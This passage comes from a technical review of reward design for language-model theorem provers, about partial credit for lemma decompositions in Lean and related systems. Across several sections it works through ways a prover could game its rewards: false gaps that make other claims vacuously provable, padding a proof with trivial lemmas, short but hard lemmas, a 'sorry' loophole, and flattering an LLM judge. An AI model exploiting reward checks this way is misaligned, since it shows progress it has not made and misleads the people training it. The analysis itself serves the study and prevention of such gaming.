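AlphaProof's search also prioritizes the open subgoal that looks hardest. In decomposition A, it would tend to work on the gap before the nine trivial lemmas. This is sensible, because proving those lemmas achieves little if the gap cannot be proved.

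AlphaProof and Evariste use combined values to guide search, as QEDCartographer does, but neither was used to test these rules as partial credit for the model that writes proofs. AlphaProof discards failed attempts and trains only on complete proofs and disproofs, and Evariste's tactic model is trained similarly by default. ProD-RL uses a product to weight training on unproved theorems, but Dong and colleagues did not compare the product with other rules.

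### Claims proved from a false gap

A gap can also make the claims around it look easier than they are. In the following version of `odd_square`, the gap `f` is false:

```lean
theorem odd_square (n k : ℤ) (hn : n = 2 * k + 1) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  have f : n = 2 * k := by
    sorry
  have g1 : 2 ∣ k * (k + 1) := by
    omega
  have g2 : n ^ 2 = 17 := by
    omega
  omega
```

The hypothesis `hn` makes `n` odd, while `f` makes it even. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so `omega` can prove every later goal. It proves `g1`, which is true and contains the main idea of the original proof. It also proves `g2`, although no integer has a square of 17. The last line proves the theorem in the same way, so this is a valid conditional proof.

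Two of the three lemmas have proofs, as in the honest version, so the share proved is still two thirds. The prover could raise that share close to 1 by adding more claims like `g2`. The product and the minimum would both be 0 if the value model correctly gave `f`, which is impossible to prove, a value of 0. But if it gave `f` a value of 0.1 and the other two lemmas values close to 1, the product would be about 0.1, which is higher than the 0.09 for decomposition B, whose two lemmas are both true.

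The obvious safeguard is to count a lemma as proved only if the prover has also proved everything its proof uses. No lemma in this example would then count. In the original `odd_square`, only `h1` would count, because `h3` uses the unproved `h2`, so the share would fall from two thirds to one third.

To find the dependencies, a system can remove a gap and recheck the later proofs. Without `f`, `omega` can prove neither `g1` nor `g2`. The system would correctly give `g1` no credit, even though `g1` is true, because this proof gives no reason to believe it.

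The rule gives `h3` no credit until the prover proves `h2`, even though the proof of `h3` is sound and depends on no other gap. A milder rule could multiply the credit for `h3` by the value estimate for `h2`, so an estimate of 0.3 would give `h3` a credit of 0.3 instead of 0 or 1. But this again relies on the value model, and if the model overrates a false gap, every claim that uses that gap would get too much credit.

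AlphaProof's search also works on some goals while others are still open. When a tactic produces several subgoals, the system makes a separate copy of the proof state for each one and closes the others with a placeholder axiom, much like `sorry`. Hubert and colleagues don't discuss false lemmas here, but their other rules guard against them. If the prover states a false lemma, the branch that uses it may become easy, but the lemma's own branch will never close, and the minimum takes the value of the worse branch. The system also checks that a complete proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms before accepting it. A false lemma can therefore waste search time, but AlphaProof will not train on a proof that depends on it.

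Detecting false gaps before rewarding anything that depends on them would help with partial credit. One test that takes little compute is to check whether an automatic tactic can derive a contradiction from the gap and the hypotheses. This catches `f`, but it misses the claim that k(k + 1) = 0. That claim is true when k is 0 or −1 and false for every other integer, so it doesn't contradict `hn`. It still makes the theorem trivial, because together with the identity in `h1` it implies that n² − 1 = 0. The test would also reject legitimate gaps inside a proof by contradiction, where the hypotheses are supposed to be inconsistent.

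A better test is to try to disprove the gap as a general statement. The values k = 1 and n = 3 are a counterexample to both `f` and the claim that k(k + 1) = 0. The test would not reject a legitimate gap inside a proof by contradiction, because a statement with inconsistent hypotheses has no counterexamples.

AlphaProof gives some reason to think that trying to disprove gaps could work at scale. Hubert and colleagues set it to disprove the given statement in half of its main training tasks. For problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad that asked for an answer as well as a proof, another model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. Lemmas in failed proofs may be harder to refute than wrong answers to competition problems. A gap that the prover fails to disprove may also still be false, so the claims that depend on it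 remain conditional.

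## Scoring a decomposition before its lemmas are proved

The product and the minimum need an estimate for every lemma that the prover hasn't proved yet, and ProD-RL learns its estimates from earlier proof attempts. A reward can also be based on a score for the decomposition itself, computed before any attempt to prove the lemmas. Such a score takes little computation and gives feedback even on theorems that the prover is far from being able to prove. It also gives no reward for proving easy facts. But it has to estimate from the statements alone whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem.

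Li and colleagues' Goedel-Code-Prover, which verifies computer programs in Lean, uses a score of this kind both to reward its 8-billion-parameter model during training and to rank decompositions when the trained model searches for a proof.

### Two tests for the lemmas

The running example is a small program called `FindSingleNumber`. It takes a list of integers in which one number appears once and every other number appears twice, and it should return the number that appears once. The theorem states that it does so for every such list.

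To decompose a theorem, the model writes several lemmas with `sorry` as their proofs, followed by a proof of the theorem. This proof must be locally correct and explicitly use every lemma. An unused lemma invalidates the whole decomposition, whereas ProD-RL's filter just removes the lemma.

A false lemma, like `f` in the previous section, can pass this first test. Li and colleagues give the example of a lemma stating that a list is empty and has positive length. To catch such lemmas, the system uses a tool called `quickcheck` to evaluate each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs, and it rejects the decomposition if it finds a single counterexample.

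On three sets of verification problems (Verina, Clever and AlgoVeri), Lean rejected between 45% and 59% of decompositions because the proof of the theorem from the lemmas failed. `quickcheck` refuted at least one lemma in 32% to 46% of runs. The first range is a share of decompositions and the second is a share of runs, so they can't be added. Without `quickcheck`, the reward would evidently have given credit for many false lemmas. `quickcheck` also found counterexamples to 47 of the 427 benchmark theorems.

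### The operator count

The score then compares the size of the lemmas with the size of the theorem. Li and colleagues write d(X) for the number of operators in a statement X. Operators include logical symbols, such as "and" and "for all", and program operations, such as addition or taking the length of a list. Variables and type annotations don't count. For a theorem G and lemmas L₁ to L_k, the score is

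r = max(1 − T · log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(L_k)/T)) / d(G), 0)

if the decomposition passes both tests, and 0 if it fails either. The term with the logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum. It is never smaller than the operator count of the largest lemma, and the constant T controls how much the other lemmas add to it.

In the paper's example, the theorem about `FindSingleNumber` has 18 operators. One lemma with 7 operators covers the number that appears once, and another with 8 covers the rest. With T = 1, their combined size is log(e⁷ + e⁸), or about 8.31, so r is 1 − 8.31/18, or about 0.54.

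Li and colleagues don't report the value of T they used, although it can change the score considerably. The table shows the scores of several decompositions of a theorem with 18 operators.

| Operators in the lemmas | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 8 in each of ten lemmas | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 and 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 18, with or without other lemmas | 0 | 0 | 0 |

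The last row holds for any T. If a lemma is as large as the theorem, the combined size is at least 18, so a plain copy of the theorem scores 0. An extra lemma always increases the combined size, so the model can't raise its score by adding side lemmas or restated hypotheses either. In this respect the score behaves much like the minimum rule.

A large T also penalizes decompositions into many small lemmas. Goedel-Code-Prover's finished proofs contain 14 lemmas on average, but the system can reach that number in several steps because it decomposes lemmas further.

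GRPO reduces the effect of these differences when valid decompositions are rare. If only one of the eight decompositions sampled for a theorem has a positive score, the size of that score cancels out, as in the earlier examples. On such theorems, the model learns to write decompositions that pass the tests, but not to prefer those that simplify the problem most.

### When short lemmas are hard

The operator count can be a very poor measure of mathematical difficulty, as `odd_square` shows. If we leave out quantifiers and implication arrows, the theorem has six operators, three in `n = 2 * k + 1` and three in `8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1`. Stated as a separate theorem, `h1` has nine, because it needs the same hypothesis and has a longer conclusion. `h3` has seven, because it needs `h2` as a hypothesis. Both are larger than the theorem, so the decomposition scores 0 even though it is a good one. `h2` contains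 the main idea but is the smallest lemma, with three operators.

Li and colleagues found the same problem when they tried the score on 32 theorems with lemmas written by people. Fourteen of the theorems were about program correctness, the kind the score was designed for. Nine of these got a positive score, and the other five got no credit even though people had found their decompositions useful. The remaining 18 theorems all got 0, including ten from Mathlib such as Lagrange's theorem and Hensel's lemma. Li and colleagues conclude that the score is not a general measure of how good a mathematical decomposition is, and they list its reliance on counting symbols among its limitations.

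Scores that are too high are more worrying in a reward, because the model can learn to seek them out. Li and colleagues give no examples, but one is easy to construct. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, can be stated in a few symbols but has remained unproved since 1742. If a decomposition of a long theorem left a gap that short and that hard, its score would be close to 1.

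Definitions can also make a hard lemma look small. Mathlib defines `Odd`, so a prover could propose the lemma "if n is odd, then 8 divides n² − 1", which just restates `odd_square`. If `Odd` counts as one operator, the lemma has four operators to the theorem's six and scores 0.33. If the counter expands the definition, the lemma also has six operators and scores 0.

The paper's example suggests that the counter includes operators from inside some definitions. The statement of the theorem about `FindSingleNumber` mentions only the program, its precondition and its postcondition, yet the 18 operators counted include list functions that appear inside those definitions. But one of the 18 is `filterlist`, a recursive function defined in the program. It counts the same as a plus sign, although proving anything about it takes an induction over the list.

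### Counterexamples that random testing misses

Random testing quickly refutes lemmas that are false for many inputs, such as the claim from the previous section that k(k + 1) = 0. But if a lemma fails on only one input in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random tests will find no counterexample. If it fails on one in 10,000, the chance is 90%.

Hypotheses make the test weaker, because an input can refute a lemma only if it satisfies the lemma's hypotheses. Lemmas about `FindSingleNumber` assume a list in which one number appears once and the others twice. If the tool draws numbers independently from a wide range, they will seldom repeat, so nearly every list that satisfies this assumption will have only one element. A lemma that is true for lists of length one and false for all longer lists could easily pass.

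These weaknesses are inferred from how the test works. Li and colleagues count the lemmas that `quickcheck` refuted, but not the false ones it let through. At inference time, a false lemma that passes the test only wastes effort, because Lean will never accept a proof of it. In training, a decomposition containing such a lemma gets its full score, which isn't reduced when the lemma later goes unproved.

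### Why proving the lemmas earns no reward

Li and colleagues deliberately kept proof results out of the reinforcement learning reward. One model learns both to decompose theorems and to prove lemmas. A decomposition gets a graded score between 0 and 1, while a proof attempt gets either 0 or 1, and usually 0. They say that when the two are simply combined, the updates for decomposition dominate and the model stops improving at proving lemmas.

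They therefore train decomposition with GRPO and the operator score, and train proving by imitating successful proofs. The model tries each lemma first. If it fails too often, a stronger outside model tries, and a successful proof from either model becomes a training example. The proposed lemmas also join the pool of theorems that the model practises decomposing.

This arrangement avoids one problem with counting proved lemmas, because the model gets no decomposition credit for choosing lemmas it can easily prove. But it also ignores the best evidence of a lemma's difficulty, which is whether the model's attempts to prove it succeed. If the model proposes a short lemma and fails to prove it a hundred times, the decomposition's score stays the same, whereas ProD-RL's value estimate would fall.

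### How well the score predicts a proof

On Verina, Li and colleagues compared the score with whether the system went on to prove the theorem. They report an AUROC of 0.903, which means that a randomly chosen proved theorem has a better score than a randomly chosen unproved one about 90% of the time.

The comparison, however, used the raw score, before the step that makes it relative to the size of the theorem. Short theorems tend to have good raw scores even when their decompositions are poor, and they are probably easier to prove anyway, so some of the correlation may come from the theorems and not from their decompositions. In training, GRPO uses the reward to compare several decompositions of the same theorem. Testing the score for this purpose would require checking whether the better-scoring decompositions of a given theorem lead to proofs more often.

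The complete system proved 62.0% of the 427 theorems in the three benchmarks. The best competing system, BFS-Prover-V2, proved 23.8% with 128 attempts per theorem, but Li and colleagues note that the two systems did not use equal amounts of computation. To see which parts mattered, they swapped other models into the two roles and measured what percentage of Verina's 189 theorems each combination proved.

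| Model that decomposes | Model that proves the lemmas | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini-3-Flash | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Gemini-3-Flash | 54.4 |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini-3-Flash | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2 |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8 |

Adding decomposition and search, using models with no special training for the task, produces by far the largest gain, 34.8 percentage points. Replacing GPT-5.2-Pro with the trained model as decomposer adds 3.8 points when Gemini-3-Flash proves the lemmas and 9.6 when the trained model proves them. The trained model was trained with both supervised and reinforcement learning, so these differences don't show how much the reward contributed.

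In a separate comparison, the model proved 66.1% of the Verina theorems within 32 runs after supervised training alone, and 68.8% after reinforcement learning was added. The gain was 2.2 points with 1 run, 1.1 points (about two theorems) with 10, and 3.2 points (about six theorems) with 20. Li and colleagues could do only one training run, and they acknowledge that this doesn't establish statistical significance. They attribute most of the system's performance to the search and the supervised training.

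Some of this small gain may not come from the operator score, because during reinforcement learning the model also kept imitating new proofs of lemmas, some written by the stronger outside model. But the score had already helped before reinforcement learning began, because the 281,000 decompositions used for supervised training all had a score above 0. A fuller test would compare reinforcement learning with and without the score, and supervised training with and without this filter.

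### Language models as judges

A language model can read a lemma and judge its difficulty in a way that a symbol count can't. Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, use such a judge in training. Their system, a successor to Seed-Prover, first writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language. A second model, called the sketch model, turns this into a Lean decomposition, and a third model proves the lemmas. The sketch model gets a reward of 1 if its decomposition

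- contains at least three lemmas
- passes Lean's check with the lemmas assumed
- gets a quality score of at least 0.7 from the judge

and −1 otherwise. Chen and colleagues consider a decomposition valuable if its lemmas are true and the hardest of them is strictly easier than the theorem.

Before the judge scores a decomposition, a language model that specializes in informal proofs tries to prove or refute each lemma. A single invalid lemma makes the reward −1. This model reasons about the statement, so it can find a rare counterexample that random testing would miss, but its verdict may be wrong. It also has to account for Lean's conventions, such as defining 1/0 as 0, which can make a lemma that is true in a textbook false in Lean. The model's instructions list such conventions, whereas `quickcheck` applies them automatically because it evaluates the lemma in Lean.

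The judge's instructions ban most of the empty lemmas described earlier. It must reject a decomposition if any lemma is trivial, repeats a hypothesis or restates the theorem. It must also reject wrapper lemmas, which take the other lemmas as hypotheses and have the same conclusion as the theorem. In `odd_square`, a wrapper would be the lemma "if `h1` and `h2` hold, then 8 divides n² − 1", with `sorry` as its proof. The proof of the theorem would then be a single call to the wrapper, and the step that combines `h1` and `h2` would remain unproved.

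Side lemmas also reduce the quality score, because the judge multiplies it by the share of lemmas that the main proof uses. If the proof uses only two of three lemmas, the score can't exceed 0.67 and the reward is −1. (The judge's scale runs to 10, so the threshold of 0.7 presumably corresponds to 7.)

Some of these rules are too strict, and others may be too lenient. The judge should treat a lemma as trivial if mechanical rewriting with `ring` proves it. Since `ring` proves `h1`, an honest decomposition of `odd_square` might get −1. The quality score may be too lenient. It gives a weight of 0.4 to how well the lemmas match an ideal plan and 0.6 to how useful they are. Lemmas that don't significantly reduce the difficulty can still get 5 out of 10 for usefulness, so if they match the plan perfectly, they score 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, which is just enough for the full reward.

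A model trained against a judge may also learn which descriptions and groupings of lemmas the judge scores highly. The binary reward limits this incentive a little, since the sketch model gains nothing by raising a score that is already acceptable. But a decomposition that wrongly passes still gets as much reward as an excellent one.

Chen and colleagues report that the whole system solved 580 of the 660 problems in their version of PutnamBench. The model that proves lemmas solved 359 on its own, though with a different amount of computation. The informal proofs and decompositions therefore seem to help a great deal. These results don't measure how much the sketch model gained from its reward, or how often the judge was right.

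*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) also uses a language model as a critic to rate subgoals, but the ratings only guide a search and aren't used to train any model. The system proposes subgoals in ordinary language, so Lean can't check them. The critic rates each subgoal five times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the search adds the average, divided by 100, to the share of proof attempts that Lean accepts.

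Each attempt tries to prove the whole theorem, using the subgoal as guidance. Until one succeeds, their success rate is 0 and only the critic's ratings guide the search. With 32 attempts per problem and an 8-billion-parameter prover, the search solved 26 of 659 PutnamBench problems, compared with 18 for independent attempts.

Bodla and Yang also found that a common check for gaps, scanning a proof for the word `sorry`, can miss them. When they searched with DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7-billion-parameter model at 128 attempts per problem, 19 of the apparent proofs on PutnamBench passed the scan but still depended on `sorryAx`. The scan could also miss a gap in the proof that derives a theorem from its lemmas. The axiom list alone wouldn't reveal that gap, because `sorryAx` is already on the list when the lemmas are unproved. The system would have to supply the lemmas as hypotheses and then check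 the list.

### Predicting what a solver can prove

A lemma's difficulty also depends on the prover attempting it. Quarry, a Rocq system from *Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026), estimates how hard a lemma is for CoqHammer. This tool passes goals to conventional automated provers and turns any proof they find into one that Rocq can check.

At each step, Quarry has a language model propose up to eight decompositions and uses Rocq to discard those in which the theorem doesn't follow from the lemmas. It then predicts how difficult each remaining lemma is, because running CoqHammer on all of them would take too long, at up to 30 seconds each. The prediction is a weighted sum of 28 features, such as the length of the goal and the numbers of hypotheses and logical connectives. Quarry scores each decomposition by the predicted difficulty of its hardest lemma and by default pursues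 only the one with the lowest score.

Zhang and colleagues used past attempts on 200 theorems from other projects to choose the weights, so that successful decompositions would score lower than failed ones. They then tested several versions of the ranking on the same recorded decompositions. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved in each of three benchmarks.

| Ranking | CoqGym100 | Wigderson100 | TransBench58 |
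|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 49 | 12 |
| Hardest lemma | 55 | 52 | 16 |
| Sum over lemmas | 53 | 51 | 14 |
| Mean over lemmas | 50 | 49 | 10 |
| Hardest lemma, features of the written statement only | 49 | 51 | 9 |

Ranking by the mean did no better than no ranking, which Zhang and colleagues explain by saying that the mean tends to hide one hard lemma among easy ones. The best ranking gained only two to four theorems over no ranking, but the differences point in the same direction on all three benchmarks. They are rare experimental evidence for judging a decomposition by its hardest part.

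The last row is relevant to Goedel-Code-Prover's operator count. The nine features in that row are mostly the lemma's length and counts of various symbols in it. On two of the three benchmarks, ranking by these features was worse than not ranking. The more useful features came from the proof state after Rocq had moved the hypotheses into the context, where CoqHammer would find them. This isn't a direct test of the operator count, which includes the contents of some definitions and applies to a different prover. But it compares decompositions of the same theorem, which the AUROC of 0.903 does not.

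Zhang and colleagues concede that their features can miss difficulty hidden behind definitions. In Quarry, this only wastes some search time, because the language model doesn't train on the ranking. If the prediction were used as a reward, a model could learn to hide hard claims behind definitions.

A more direct approach is to reward a subgoal for how much it helps the solver. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different problem, finding a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. One model proposes an intermediate result as a subgoal, and a second, frozen model writes the next piece of the program. The first model earns more reward when its subgoal makes the second model more likely to write the correct piece.

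On a benchmark of list-processing problems, this system solved 73.6% of the tasks, compared with 66.5% when the first model learned only to imitate reference subgoals. Yet the imitating model matched the reference subgoal 79.2% of the time, while the model trained with the solver's feedback matched it only 31.7% of the time. A decomposition that looks right to a person is therefore not always the best one for a particular solver, which is a reason to be wary of judges that compare lemmas with an ideal plan.

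The solver's feedback was not a safe reward by itself. Zenkner and colleagues normally combined it with imitation of the reference subgoals. In the one run they tried without imitation, the model drifted toward degenerate subgoals that happened to work with the solver on the training data, and it solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks.

The reward also requires a correct program for every training task. The equivalent for a theorem prover would be a known proof of each target theorem, but partial credit is most needed for theorems that have no known proof.

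## Provers that use subgoals for training but reward only complete proofs

Several strong provers are trained on subgoals but rewarded only for complete proofs. When a theorem is too hard, the system takes subgoals from it and gives each one to the prover as a separate theorem, with full reward for a complete proof. This avoids having to score unfinished proofs, which would mean combining the results of their lemmas or estimating how hard the open ones are, and a prover can exploit mistakes in either.

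### How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 makes easier problems

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* uses DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, to plan proofs and a 7-billion-parameter prover to fill in the details. General-purpose models struggle to write complete Lean proofs, so DeepSeek-V3 writes only a sketch. It analyses the theorem in ordinary language, breaks the proof into steps, and states each step as a `have` lemma with `sorry` in place of the proof.

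The system then turns each lemma into a separate theorem, in two versions. One replaces the conclusion of the original theorem with the lemma. The other also adds the earlier lemmas as hypotheses. For `h3` in `odd_square`, the two versions would be:

```lean
theorem h3_alone (n k : ℤ) (hn : n = 2 * k + 1) :
    8 ∣ 4 * (k * (k + 1)) := by
  sorry

theorem h3_given (n k : ℤ) (hn : n = 2 * k + 1)
    (h1 : n ^ 2 - 1 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)))
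    (h2 : 2 ∣ k * (k + 1)) :
    8 ∣ 4 * (k * (k + 1)) := by
  omega
```

The first version is much harder because the prover has to discover that k(k + 1) is even, while the second can be proved with one call to `omega`.

To prove the original theorem, the small prover works on the versions of the lemmas that include the earlier lemmas as hypotheses. If it proves them all, the system inserts the proofs into the sketch to complete the proof. The developers collected theorems that the small prover couldn't prove in one piece but whose lemmas it had all proved. They joined each finished proof to DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning, which gave them hundreds of examples of a plan followed by a Lean proof that carries it out. The main 671-billion-parameter model trained on these examples before reinforcement learning.

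Both versions of the lemmas also become practice problems for expert iteration, in which each round covers only problems that the prover hasn't yet solved. The final stage is GRPO on problems chosen to be challenging but that the model could already sometimes solve, with 256 problems per round and 32 attempts at each.

Each statement earns a binary reward, but a lemma's proof can become training data even if the original theorem stays unproved. This is the same partial credit that expert iteration gives to the proof of `h1` in the comparison with ProD-RL. The prover gets no credit for stating the lemma.

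### Why easy lemmas do less harm as separate problems

In this pipeline, DeepSeek-V3 chooses the lemmas but isn't trained on the results, so training doesn't push it to choose easy ones. The prover is rewarded for proofs and can't increase its reward by stating side lemmas.

Easy problems also tend to drop out of training. For example, the prover will solve the restatement `r` in the first round of expert iteration, and later rounds will leave it out. If `r` did reach the GRPO stage, all 32 attempts would succeed and the prover would learn nothing from it.

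Decomposition A, the earlier example, has nine trivial lemmas and one gap as hard as the theorem. The trivial lemmas would likewise leave the pool almost at once, and the prover would keep working on the gap.

Choosing problems therefore serves much of the same purpose as the filters in ProD-RL, but it can also fail. Nothing prevents DeepSeek-V3 from writing sketches full of easy lemmas, whose proofs take computation to generate and check and then stay in the training data.

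False lemmas cause a different problem because they can make later false subgoals provable. Suppose a sketch of `odd_square` contains the false lemma `f`, that n = 2k, followed by `g2`, that n² = 17. With `f` as a hypothesis, `g2` becomes "if n = 2k + 1 and n = 2k, then n² = 17". This is a valid theorem because its hypotheses contradict each other, and a proof of it counts as a full success. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* describes no test for such contradictions. The version of `g2` without `f` is false, so the prover can't earn any reward from it.

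The method also lacks ProD-RL's credit for promising decompositions. If the small prover proves nine of a sketch's ten lemmas, those nine proofs can become training data, but the sketch isn't used as an example of how to plan a proof. The model therefore learns planning only from sketches that the small prover can complete, and later from its own complete proofs.

With this pipeline, DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 90.2% of the MiniF2F validation problems, close to the 671-billion-parameter model's 91.0%. These problems were also a source of the practice subgoals, and the published results don't include a run without subgoal problems. On the test problems, the large model proved 82.4% within 32 attempts when it wrote out its reasoning and 73.8% when it didn't. The reasoning mode was trained with the planning examples and reinforcement learning, but it also produced about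 nine times as much text, so the difference can't be attributed to the lemmas alone.

### The reward for keeping the planned lemmas

During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's developers noticed that the model's Lean proofs often departed from the lemmas in its written plan. For the early steps of training, they added a consistency reward that penalizes a proof for leaving out planned lemmas. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems that need several steps, but give no formula for the reward and no figures for the improvement.

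As described, this reward doesn't count lemmas, so the prover gains nothing by adding `r` and `s` to a plan it would have kept anyway. But the prover writes both the plan and the proof, so it can avoid the penalty by planning only lemmas that are easy to keep. The published description is unclear about whether the penalty also applies to failed proofs, which affects how much this matters.

If consistency can increase the reward only for accepted proofs, empty lemmas are mostly harmless. The prover still has to prove the theorem, and a plan made of empty lemmas earns no more than a plan made of useful ones. There might be a small disadvantage when the prover discovers that a planned lemma is unnecessary, because dropping it would reduce the reward.

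If the penalty also applies to failed proofs, GRPO could magnify it. Suppose all 32 attempts fail, 24 of them keep their planned lemmas, and the other 8 each leave one out and receive the same penalty. The 24 would get an advantage of about 0.58 and the 8 about −1.73, however small the penalty was. The update would favor keeping to a plan regardless of its quality, and a plan made up of `r` and `s` is about as easy to keep as any. A lemma with `sorry` as its proof might even count as kept. This risk is limited because the developers used the reward only early in training and on problems where the model had some chance of success.

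### Problems taken from failed proofs

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) takes subgoals from failed proof attempts. Lean's `extract_goal` tactic writes out an open goal and its hypotheses as a separate theorem. Since the failed attempt may have reached a false goal, both the extracted statement and its negation are added to the training problems. The prover can then succeed by refuting a false subgoal, which is the test for false gaps that AlphaProof's training suggested. Adding negations doesn't help with a goal that has contradictory hypotheses, because such a goal is vacuously true.

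In a second method, a general-purpose model, Qwen3-32B, suggests new problems in ordinary language. The problems are simpler when a theorem is unsolved and harder variants when it is solved. Another model translates the suggestions into Lean, and Qwen3-32B then judges each one four times for correctness and difficulty. Lin and colleagues wanted to avoid losing hard and valuable problems, so the system discards a statement as too simple only if all four judgments agree.

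The judge is told to treat simple calculations, simple algebra and inequalities with an easy sum-of-squares proof as too simple, but not to label problems about integers as simple. The side lemma `s`, that n² is not negative for an integer n, fits both descriptions, so the judge could easily keep it.

Reinforcement learning has a stricter filter. The prover attempts each problem eight times, and the update uses only problems that the prover solves at least once but in no more than 75% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, a problem with a 30% success rate passes this filter about 94% of the time, while one with a 95% success rate passes about 6% of the time. An easy lemma that gets past the judge will therefore rarely affect this stage. But Lin and colleagues also used the synthetic problems in an earlier round of supervised training, where the success-rate rule doesn't apply.

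At the other extreme, a problem with a 1% success rate passes about 8% of the time. Extracted subgoals are therefore useful mainly if their success rates fall between these extremes.

Lin and colleagues also removed what they call group normalization from GRPO. If this means they no longer divide by the group's standard deviation, small differences in reward would stay small. In the first section's example, where one of four failed attempts earns 0.01 for a lemma, that attempt's advantage would be 0.0075 instead of about 1.7. Lin and colleagues don't give partial credit, but this version would give a designer who added it much better control over its influence.

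### Reusing a failed proof without scoring it

In half of the reinforcement learning inputs, Lin and colleagues give the prover a failed proof with Lean's error messages and ask for a corrected version. The prover can reuse the sound parts of the failed proof, and the system doesn't need to score them separately. The prover gets no reward for an empty lemma unless it completes the proof.

The 32-billion-parameter model proved 90.4% of the MiniF2F test problems within 32 attempts with two rounds of correction, and 88.1% without correction. On PutnamBench, correction raised the number solved from 43 to 57 of 644. Some of this gain may come from the higher token limit, which was 40,000 with correction and 30,000 without. But performance fell significantly when Lin and colleagues withheld Lean's error messages, which suggests that the messages helped.

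They also tried a more targeted repair, in which the system extracts the unsolved subgoal, has the prover work on it separately, and inserts any successful proof into the original attempt. With the same budget, this improved MiniF2F results by one to two percentage points.

Other provers rely more heavily on complete proofs. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) gives a reward only after Lean has checked the whole proof. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) trains a prover with large-scale reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-72B, another general-purpose model. According to *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Kimina-Prover's developers built their initial examples by working backward from complete formal proofs and informal versions of them, using general reasoning models to reconstruct the thinking in between. A decomposition with a gap can't contribute to examples built this way.

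### Aristotle's lemmas

*Aristotle* describes the system Harmonic used to solve five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its prover searches for a proof step by step and trains by imitating the proofs it finds, so credit for a lemma depends on whether its proof enters the training data. Harmonic includes proofs of subgoals, presenting each subgoal as if it had been the main theorem. Like Dong and colleagues, Harmonic compares this to hindsight experience replay. The nontriviality filter mentioned earlier should remove some of the easy proofs, but Harmonic doesn't give its rules.

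For the hardest problems, Harmonic also trains the model while it is working on them. The system attempts the main theorem along with many lemmas. If the theorem remains unsolved, the system retrains the model on records of those attempts and tries again. This is partial credit, since what the model learns from the lemmas affects its next attempt at the theorem before it has received any reward for proving it.

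Harmonic reports that this training let Aristotle solve difficult problems that the original model couldn't solve with the same search budget, and that lemmas from different proof sketches helped each other. It gives no figures for these gains. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of training on lemmas from that of training on attempts at the main theorem.

In a separate process, a language model writes an informal proof and is instructed to restructure it as a series of lemmas, each with a very short proof. The instructions deliberately favor easy lemmas, while the training filter is meant to exclude trivial proofs. These aims are compatible because a lemma that helps to finish a proof can still be of little use for training.

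When an attempt fails, the system marks each lemma as proved or unproved and asks the language model for a revised list, which keeps the proved lemmas and adds new ones. Harmonic tells the model to consider that the strategy may be wrong and that the steps may be too large. Even one unproved lemma is therefore a reason to change the plan or split that lemma further, however many easy lemmas have been proved.

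Aristotle's search works first on the goal that looks hardest among those left by a step, and it can also try to prove a goal's negation. Its value model trains on proved goals and on nearby goals that the search has disproved or has failed to prove after significant effort. Requiring significant effort should make a failure better evidence that a goal is hard than it is in ProD-RL.

### Penalizing `sorry`

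*HybridProver* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) penalizes proofs with gaps instead of only withholding reward from them. It trains an Isabelle prover with GRPO on 16 attempts per theorem. The reward is 1.0 for an accepted proof, 0.2 for a well-formed proof that fails the check, 0 for invalid output, and −0.2 for output that contains `sorry`.

Hu and colleagues give the 0.2 reward for valid syntax, not for proved lemmas. They call the proofs that earn it partially correct, but a proof can have valid syntax even if every step is wrong.

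They say the final reward combines the penalty with the result of the check, but they don't give the exact formula. The table shows how the outcome depends on the formula and on whether the check accepts a proof with `sorry`.

| Output | If −0.2 replaces the reward | If the system adds −0.2 to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proof without `sorry` | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Well-formed but rejected proof without `sorry` | 0.2 | 0.2 |
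| Well-formed proof with `sorry`, counted as rejected | −0.2 | 0 |
| Proof with `sorry`, counted as accepted | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The case in the last row would be a serious loophole, because the prover could earn 0.8 on any theorem with a single `sorry`. This is worth guarding against because another part of HybridProver relies on Isabelle accepting `sorry` when it checks a sketch. A safer reward would treat every proof with a gap as failed before applying any penalty.

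Even without this loophole, the penalty can train the prover to replace `sorry` with a wrong step on hard theorems, although neither brings it closer to a proof. Suppose all 16 attempts are well formed and fail, with eight containing wrong steps and eight containing `sorry`. The first eight get an advantage of 1 and the others −1.

This penalty does little harm in HybridProver because the prover doesn't have to mark its own gaps. When its attempts fail, the system checks the proof of each subgoal separately while assuming the others. It keeps the proofs that Isabelle accepts and replaces the rest with `sorry`. A second model and Sledgehammer then try to fill these gaps. The same penalty would be a poor choice for Goedel-Code-Prover, whose decompositions have to contain `sorry`.

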